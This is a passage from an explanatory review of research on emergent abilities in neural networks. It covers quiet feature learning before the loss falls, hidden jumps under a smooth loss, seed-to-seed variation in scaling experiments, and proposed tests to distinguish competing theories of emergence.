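Even if the probability of each digit rises smoothly, the network may be learning in discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues describe polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several mechanisms, each of which shifts the probabilities when the network learns it. Suppose five mechanisms each lower the loss on a digit by 0.3 nats, starting from 1.6. The probability of the right digit goes from 20% to 27%, 37%, 50%, 67% and finally 90%. Measured on a handful of models, these steps would look like a smooth curve. This is a fair reply to the claim that smooth scores show smooth learning, but the explanation would fit any falling loss curve.

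In their reply, Nayak and Varshney accept that the choice of metric matters but maintain that a model really does gain the ability to combine skills at the threshold, whatever score researchers use to detect it. To test either reply, researchers need evidence other than benchmark scores. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal activity.

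### Progress before the loss falls

The loss is a continuous measure, but it can fail to reflect progress inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems with known solution methods, including binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. For each computing budget, they tried many model sizes and training settings and kept the run with the lowest loss.

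On six of the ten tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of budgets and then dropped rapidly. Similar drops appeared within single training runs. On the number-sequence task, the drop did not appear with eight numbers, only with longer sequences.

Naidu and colleagues then searched the networks for the intermediate results that a standard method would use, such as the carries in addition. They trained a linear formula to read each result from the network's internal activity and compared its accuracy with the same test on an untrained network. Some results, called "quiet features", became readable while the loss was still nearly flat. Others, called "loud features", became readable during or after the drop in loss.

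A network can learn a useful feature without lowering its loss. In binary addition, for example, each digit of the answer is the parity of two input digits and a carry. A network that computes only the carry still predicts the digit no better than chance, as does a network that uses only two of the three relevant positions in a sparse parity puzzle. The parts can therefore develop gradually with no visible gain until the network can combine them.

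To check whether the trained networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues erased them. In 16-digit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. In the graph search, erasing the list of points waiting to be visited raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. But erasing one feature, an input digit needed for the next position, made no difference in 16-digit addition and a large difference in 32-digit addition.

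These results fit the idea that a composite skill appears when its last part is in place. But features did not always appear in the order the standard method needs them, and many quiet features again became harder to read at the largest budgets, perhaps because the networks had found another solution. The erasures took place in networks that had largely solved the task, so they don't show that the early features were already in use before the drop.

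Baherwani and colleagues have more direct evidence from language models. They brought out an ability before it appeared in ordinary training by intervening on a small part of a model's attention, so the model must already have had most of what the task required.

### Jumps that a smooth loss conceals

Many sudden gains at different times can also add up to a smooth curve. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares an ordinary training run of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, with a run in which training suppressed an attention pattern that follows grammar. The ordinary model's use of short and long stretches of context seemed to improve all at once. The altered model improved at one length after another, and its overall loss fell much more gradually. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the snapshots of the ordinary model were further apart around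 the time it improved.

Kangaslahti and colleagues searched for such concealed changes in their model of three-digit addition. They grouped digits by how the loss on them changed, then counted the groups whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off. No groups met this criterion when they used the ordinary loss, but 2% did when they split the loss by individual parameters, and 36% did when they split it by their chosen directions. This shows that the model kept improving in ways that did not show up in the total loss, but it does not show how abrupt those improvements were.

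### The same model trained many times

Most scaling studies train one model per size, so a jump between two sizes might be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size that differed only in random seed. The models learned addition on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on sums with 40.

At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception to this gradual rise was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible.

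The split remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so harsh scoring didn't cause it. The addition models therefore needed a minimum size to learn the skill, and above that size the chance of learning it rose steadily.

Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success 71% of the time, and it could fall between any two adjacent sizes. About a quarter of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. With enough runs, the researcher could forecast the chance of success at each size, but not whether the next run will succeed.

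Two further experiments came closer to ordinary language. Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored close to zero and others scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. The losses also fell into two groups. A model three times the size scored at least 25% in nearly every run. Much of the gain from near zero therefore came from learning to answer in the required format, not from knowledge.

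In the other experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fitted two different grammatical rules. They were then tested on sentences where the rules give different answers. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%. Six-layer models scored 100% in most runs and 0% in some, so they nearly always followed one rule consistently, but chance influenced which one.

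The quantization model can explain why a network must reach a minimum size to learn a skill, since it needs enough capacity for that skill. The model can't explain why networks of the same size, trained on the same data, end up with different skills, because it assumes that skills are learned in a fixed order. The random-graph theorem allows such differences but doesn't predict them.

### Observations that would separate the theories

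The extended quantization model would gain support if extra training examples of a composite's rarest part made the composite appear earlier, while extra examples of its other parts did not. It also predicts that composites sharing that part will appear together. It would lose support if a language model had every part but still failed to combine them, unless one could identify combination as a separate quantum beforehand.

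The giant-component models predict that changing which skills appear together can produce a sudden gain even if the frequency of every skill stays fixed, whereas the extended quantization model predicts no effect. Researchers could test this by starting with two groups of skills that never share a text. A model should be unable to combine skills across the groups. Rearranging the skills so that a modest number of texts bridge the groups should then make many cross-group combinations possible at once, including pairs that no text contains.

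Testing the random-graph theorem requires measuring how errors are spread across skills rather than the shape of any one curve. If a model misunderstood few texts but failed at more skills than the theorem allows, the texts could not be mixing skills at random. Error rates within the theorem's limits would support its assumptions, although other theories could predict the same spread.

The scoring explanation predicts that the probability of each correct token rises smoothly in every run, and that accuracy follows from those probabilities. If runs split into two groups on a continuous measure, that is evidence against it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* points out that even a real jump on one task can't show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several pieces at once. To find out, researchers would have to track many tasks with shared parts across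 repeated runs and inspect the network to see which parts it had before the jump.
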